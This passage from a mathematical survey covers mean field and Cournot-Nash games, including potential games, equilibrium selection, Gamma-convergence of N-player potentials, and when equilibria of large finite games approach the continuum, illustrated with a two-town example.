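| Below −b/2 | Yes | No |

Gangbo and Mészáros use the case b = 0 and a = 1 to show that the conditions differ.

A game can fail to be monotone even if players dislike being close. In another of their examples, the cost of meeting someone is 1 up to a distance of 1 and 0 beyond a distance of 2. Suppose everyone is at 0, and then half of them move to −1 and half to 1. The cost at 0 is still 1, but at −1 and 1, which gained players, it falls from 1 to ½. If the cost of meeting is smooth, a sufficiently curved geography cost still makes the energy displacement convex.

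Conversely, monotone games may have solutions that are not smooth. Suppose that players do not affect one another at all, so that the game is trivially monotone. Each player pays ½|v|² for moving and ends with the cost −√(1 + y²), which rewards her for getting away from 0. With time t left, a player at 0 chooses y to minimise

y²/(2t) − √(1 + y²).

When t ≤ 1, a player who starts at 0 stays there, because the travel cost, with curvature 1/t, is convex enough to offset the end cost, whose curvature is never below −1. When t > 1, she has two equally good end points, ±√(t² − 1). If everyone starts at 0, any division of the players between these two points is an equilibrium. At t = 2, the slope of a player's lowest cost as a function of her starting point jumps from 0.87 to −0.87 at 0.

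The conditions also require different properties of L. Along mixtures, we describe the population by its density and the flow of players through each place. The movement cost is then convex whenever L is convex in velocity, even if some ground is much harder to cross than the rest. Averaging paths may send players across that ground, so the condition for averaged paths also requires L to be convex in position.

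### Which equilibrium to expect

Without either condition, more than one equilibrium may be stable, as in the two-town game. *Two-point boundary value problems for quasi-monotone dynamical systems* (2025) proves that a class of mean field games without noise has at least two stable solutions.

Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, study which equilibria the potential selects. Here is a simple game of the kind they consider. Players start at 0 and move along a line for one unit of time. They pay half the square of their velocity and half the square of their position at each moment. At the end, each pays half the squared distance from 3 tanh(m), where m is the players' average final position. The best path to a final position y costs ½·coth(1)·y², so in equilibrium

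(coth(1) + 1)m = 3 tanh(m).

The solutions are 0 and about ±0.97. Up to a constant, the potential is ½(coth(1) + 1)m² − 3 log cosh(m). It is about −0.15 at the two outer solutions and zero at the solution 0, which is a local maximum.

Cecchin and Dianetti add independent noise to the players' movements and let the number of players grow. They prove that the average position can approach only paths that minimise the potential, so it does not stay at 0 in this game. For almost every initial average there is only one such path. In their symmetric examples with two minimisers, the average approaches each with probability one half. Earlier proofs that the average approaches only minimisers covered only two specific one-dimensional models.

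Guo and colleagues obtain convergence for a wider class of games, but only for equilibria already selected by minimising an approximate potential. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) instead proposes adding a little noise to a simple class of games with several equilibria and selecting the equilibrium that remains as the noise vanishes. This rule works for almost every starting population that occupies finitely many points. It is not yet clear whether it extends to all starting populations, or whether the equilibria of games with finitely many players approach the ones it selects.

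## Finitely many players: when large games approach the continuum

With finitely many players, each player's move slightly shifts the distribution of actions. The continuum model describes a large finite population only if these small shifts have small effects on equilibria. The effects can be large, because a slight change in costs can make a player switch to a very different action.

### A potential for N players

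Suppose that N players have types x₁, …, x_N and choose actions y₁, …, y_N. In the game that Machado and colleagues study, player i pays

c(xᵢ,yᵢ) + L(yᵢ) + (2/N) Σ_{j≠i} H(yᵢ,yⱼ).

Here L is a cost of the action itself, like the geography term, and H is symmetric. The company cost k of the earlier games corresponds to 2H. The potential is

J_N = (1/N) Σᵢ ( c(xᵢ,yᵢ) + L(yᵢ) ) + (1/N²) Σ_{i≠j} H(yᵢ,yⱼ),

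where the last sum counts each pair of players twice, once in each order. The terms of J_N that contain yᵢ therefore add up to

(1/N) ( c(xᵢ,yᵢ) + L(yᵢ) + (2/N) Σ_{j≠i} H(yᵢ,yⱼ) ),

which is player i's own cost divided by N. If she alone moves, nothing else in J_N changes. Hence N·J_N is a potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense, and any choice of actions that minimises J_N is a Nash equilibrium.

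To check this on a small case, let players A, B and C live at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on the road between the two towns. Each player's cost is the distance she travels plus 0.5 for each player in the other town, so H is 0.75 for two players in different towns and 0 otherwise.

| In town 0 | In town 1 | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | 3J₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Nobody | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
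| A, B | C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| A | B, C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Nobody | A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

From each row to the next, one player moves to town 1. C's move raises her cost by 0.4, B's move raises hers by 0.2, and A's move lowers hers by 0.2. Each move changes 3J₃ by the same amount as the mover's cost. This is not true of the sum of all three costs, which C's move raises by 1.4, from 1.3 to 2.7.

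The first and last rows are both Nash equilibria, but only the first minimises J₃. If players may choose at random, there is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which C always goes to town 1, A goes there with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Its expected value of 3J₃ is 1.86, more than in either of the other two equilibria.

The link between finite and continuum potentials doesn't depend on pairwise costs. Cheung and Lahkar (2018) showed that a potential game with a continuum of players and a continuum of actions is the limit of a sequence of finite potential games.

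### When costs vary continuously

In their 2014 article, Blanchet and Carlier proved a convergence result without assuming a potential. They assume that a player's cost changes by at most ω(r) when her type, her action or the distribution of the others' actions moves by a distance r. The function ω tends to zero with r and is the same for every number of players N. They measure distance between distributions by W₁, as in their theorem on best replies.

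Let D be the greatest distance between two actions. Leaving one player out of the population changes the action distribution by at most D/N. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to the others, so it costs her at most 2ω(D/N) more than a best reply to the whole population. This error vanishes as N grows, so if the joint distributions of types and actions converge and the cost functions converge uniformly, the limit is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium.

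Some finite games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, without randomisation. To include mixed strategies, Blanchet and Carlier assume that costs are uniformly Lipschitz, meaning that ω(r) = Kr with the same K for every N. When opponents randomise, a player's expected cost is an average of such costs. Averaging preserves the Lipschitz bound, so the same proof applies. With K = 1, D = 1 and a thousand players, the error is at most 0.002.

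*Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* considers players whose types are drawn at random from μ, and assumes only that costs are bounded and continuous. With probability one, the pure Nash equilibria approach the set of Cournot-Nash equilibria as the number of players N grows. For a given N, an unusual draw of types can still produce an equilibrium far from this set, but the paper shows that the probability of this falls exponentially with N.

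In the two-town game with g = ½, for example, the only Cournot-Nash equilibrium is the even split. For 60 per cent of a large finite population to choose town 1 in equilibrium, the boundary must be at about 0.45 and about 60 per cent of the players must live beyond it, compared with an expected 55 per cent. The probability of this falls roughly like e^(−0.005N). If people did not care for company, 60 per cent would have to live beyond 0.5, and the probability would fall roughly like e^(−0.02N). The liking for company makes lopsided equilibria more likely because it amplifies chance imbalances in where people live.

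The same paper explains a gap between two known bounds on the price of anarchy, which Blanchet and Carlier call the cost of anarchy. For traffic games in which delays are linear in the number of users, this ratio is at most 4/3 with a continuum of drivers but can reach 5/2 with finitely many. If one fixes the roads and draws the drivers at random, the probability that the ratio exceeds 4/3 by any given amount falls faster than exponentially as the number of drivers N grows, provided that every route takes some time to travel when all of its roads are in use.

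### Gamma-convergence

These results exclude costs that jump or become infinite, such as the repulsion |y − z|^(−α), or the cost that forces a walker's path to begin at her starting point. Machado and colleagues allow such costs if the game has the pairwise form above. They ask whether the potentials J_N converge to J, and what kind of convergence is needed for the minimisers to converge too.

Pointwise convergence is not enough to determine where the minimisers converge. Let F_N be −1 at the point 1/N and 0 everywhere else on the interval from 0 to 1. At any fixed point, F_N is eventually 0, so the pointwise limit is 0 everywhere and we cannot use it to locate the limit of the minimisers.

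Functions F_N Gamma-converge to F if two conditions hold:

- Whenever x_N → x, F(x) ≤ lim inf F_N(x_N).
- For every x there is a sequence x_N → x, called a recovery sequence, with lim sup F_N(x_N) ≤ F(x).

Now let x_N minimise F_N, and suppose that x_N → x. Take any other point x′ and a recovery sequence x′_N for it. Since F_N(x_N) ≤ F_N(x′_N),

F(x) ≤ lim inf F_N(x_N) ≤ lim sup F_N(x′_N) ≤ F(x′).

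So x minimises F. In the example, the Gamma-limit is −1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere. Its minimiser is 0, the limit of the points 1/N.

For the games, the first condition requires some care because J includes each player's interaction with herself and J_N does not. If H lies between 0 and M, the missing terms add up to at most M/N. If H is unbounded, Machado and colleagues cap it at M, let N go to infinity, and then raise the cap. With the repulsion |y − z|^(−α), J is infinite when finitely many players each occupy a single point, but J_N is finite as long as no two of them share a point.

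We can build a recovery sequence for a coupling γ by having each player choose an action at random, in the same proportions as players of her type do in γ. By the law of large numbers, the average of c + L converges to its value under γ. The interaction costs of different pairs are not independent, since each player belongs to many pairs, but their average also converges, by a version of the law for averages over pairs.

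The minimisers also need a limit. Machado and colleagues assume that, for each level, the actions at which L stays below that level form a compact set, which guarantees that a subsequence of the minimisers converges. The limit minimises J, so it is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium if, as described earlier, small groups can spread out around each action at finite cost.

### What players know about one another

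Machado and colleagues draw types independently from μ and consider two kinds of game. In the open-loop game, each player knows only her own type. Her strategy assigns an action, possibly random, to every type she might have, and she chooses it to minimise her expected cost. In the closed-loop game, every player sees all the types before choosing, so each draw of types produces its own game.

In the open-loop game, players' actions are independent because each depends only on the player's own type and randomisation. The randomness therefore averages out as N grows, and the distribution of types and actions across the population approaches a coupling that is not random. A subsequence of minimisers of the expected potential converges to a Cournot-Nash equilibrium.

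In the closed-loop game, players can all respond to the same chance feature of the draw of types, so their actions need not be independent. Machado and colleagues prove that J_N still Gamma-converges to J with probability one, though there are exceptions, such as draws in which every player has the same type. They also prove convergence for the closed-loop game when players may use only pure strategies, but leave that case open for the open-loop game. Restricting players to pure strategies does not raise the minimum of J_N, because the expected value of J_N under mixed strategies is an average of its values at pure strategies.

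The two-town game with g = 2 shows how much players' information can matter. If players know all the types, J_N is smallest when everyone goes to the town nearer to the average home. As N increases, that average keeps crossing the midpoint, so the minimising town keeps changing and the minimisers converge only along subsequences. In the open-loop game, the expected potential is the same for every N whether everyone goes to town 0 or everyone goes to town 1.

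### Nash equilibria that minimise nothing

Gamma-convergence does not cover the other Nash equilibria, such as two of the three in the game with A, B and C. Assuming that H is continuous and bounded, Machado and colleagues prove that the limit of any convergent sequence of Nash equilibria is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium. In the closed-loop game, this holds with probability one.

The proof uses their theorem that equilibria of finite social cost are critical points of J. Let γ_N describe a sequence of Nash equilibria that converges to γ, and let γ′ be any other coupling with the same distribution of types. Suppose that player i alone switches to what people of her type do in γ′. She cannot gain. Machado and colleagues write down this inequality for each player separately and average over all players. Let ν_N, ν and ν′ be the action distributions of γ_N, γ and γ′. Apart from terms of order 1/N,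 the result is

∫ (c + L) dγ′ + 2 ∬ H dν′ dν_N ≥ ∫ (c + L) dγ_N + 2 ∬ H dν_N dν_N.

In the limit this becomes

∫ (c + V[ν]) dγ′ ≥ ∫ (c + V[ν]) dγ,

which is the critical-point condition. Everyone has a deviation in the average, but each player's deviation leaves the others where they were. The inequality therefore never compares J_N at two distant distributions, and it doesn't matter whether γ_N minimises anything.

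In the two-town game with g > 1, the even split is such a limit even though it maximises J. Let N homes be evenly spaced along the road, and let a player who lives at x choose town 1 with probability

½ + (N/g)(x − ½),

or with probability 0 or 1 where this formula gives a value outside that range. This is a Nash equilibrium. Only about g players near the midpoint randomise, and everyone else goes to the nearer town.

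The theorem can fail if H is infinite. In the earlier two-action game, any two players who choose action 1 both incur an infinite cost, and the continuum version has no equilibrium. With N players, however, there is a Nash equilibrium in which exactly one chooses action 1. Her cost is −2(N − 1)/N, each other player's cost is −2/N, and anyone who joined her would incur an infinite cost. As N grows, the population approaches one in which everybody chooses action 0, which is not an equilibrium of the continuum game. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* contains an example in which players move over time and a singular interaction causes the same failure.

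None of these results cover local crowding, because a finite population has no density. Machado and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to costs that arise among any fixed number of players, and perhaps to individual costs that are convex instead of linear in the distribution. The method does not help with games without a potential.

### From the continuum back to a finite game

The continuum model is most useful if one can solve it and then read off what a large finite population will do. Machado and colleagues prove a bound that looks helpful for this. Suppose that a player of type x₁ can always imitate a player of type x₀, and that this raises each part of the cost by at most a constant times the distance between the types. Then, for some constant C,

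| min J for μ₀ − min J for μ₁ | ≤ C·W₁(μ₀,μ₁).

To prove this, we match the two populations so that partners have types as close as possible on average, and let everyone in the second imitate her partner in the first. We then repeat the argument with the populations swapped. In the two-town game, imitating means going to the same town. The imitator's journey is at most |x₁ − x₀| longer than her partner's, and her other costs are the same, so C = 1.

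The bound controls the lowest value of J but not the distribution that attains it. With g = 2, shifting all homes slightly to the right makes town 1 the only minimiser, and shifting them slightly to the left makes town 0 the only one, so the whole population moves even though the minimum barely changes.

The bound is also too coarse to give approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small ε. A deviation that saves a player an amount s lowers J_N by only s/N, so if J_N is within δ of its minimum, we know only that no player can gain more than Nδ. In d dimensions, even the best placement of N types is typically a distance of order N^(−1/d) from a continuous μ. With δ of this size, the limit on a player's gain is of order N^(1−1/d), which stays constant when d = 1 and grows like √N when d = 2.

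For each Cournot-Nash equilibrium, a recovery sequence provides a candidate for an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. Every player does what people of her type do in the continuum. Machado and colleagues call these candidates natural but do not prove that they are approximate equilibria. The proof is short if the set of actions is compact and H is continuous. By the law of large numbers, the interaction costs in the finite game converge to V[ν], uniformly over actions. Each player is already playing a best reply to V[ν], so the most that anyone can gain by switching actions tends to zero.

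With singular costs, a few players may do badly. Suppose that N players choose random points on a line and repel one another with H = |y − z|^(−3/4). The closest two are typically about 1/N² apart, so each has a cost of order √N and would gain by moving away. Their contribution to J_N is only of order 1/√N, so the potential still converges. Carmona, in *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, allows for such exceptions by defining an approximate equilibrium as one where all but a fraction ε of the players are within ε of their best reply. A strategy is an equilibrium of the continuum game exactly when its restrictions to some sequence of finite games are approximate equilibria in this sense, with ε tending to zero.

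*On Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that equilibria of continuum games typically correspond to approximate rather than exact equilibria of finite games. There may be no exact equilibrium nearby. For example, if everyone goes to the nearer town in the two-town game with g > 1 and an even number N of evenly spaced homes, the person just left of the midpoint can gain (g − 1)/N by switching, because she does not count as her own company. With g = 2 and a thousand players, this gain is only 0.001, but her move gives the next person a larger gain from switching, and so on until everybody is in town 1. Every pure Nash equilibrium of this game has all players in one town.

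Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, found a similar problem in a model of bank runs. Each client receives private signals and withdraws her money when her signal, plus a multiple of the share of other clients who have already withdrawn, reaches a threshold. If each withdrawal triggers fewer than one other on average, the continuum equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with N clients. If each triggers clearly more than one, the continuum equilibrium is not such a limit on its own and can appear only as one of several possible outcomes in a random mixture. Nutz and colleagues therefore question whether such equilibria describe large finite games.

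The answer depends partly on which finite games one allows. In *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, Carmona and Podczeck (2021) prove that anonymous games with differentiable payoffs and many players generically have pure equilibria in which every player strictly prefers her own action, and that equilibria of the continuum game are limits of finite-game equilibria. The two-town game has such an equilibrium if equally many players live on each side of the midpoint and the gap between the two homes nearest the midpoint is slightly wider than g/N. Everyone then strictly prefers the nearer town, and the gap shrinks to zero as N grows.
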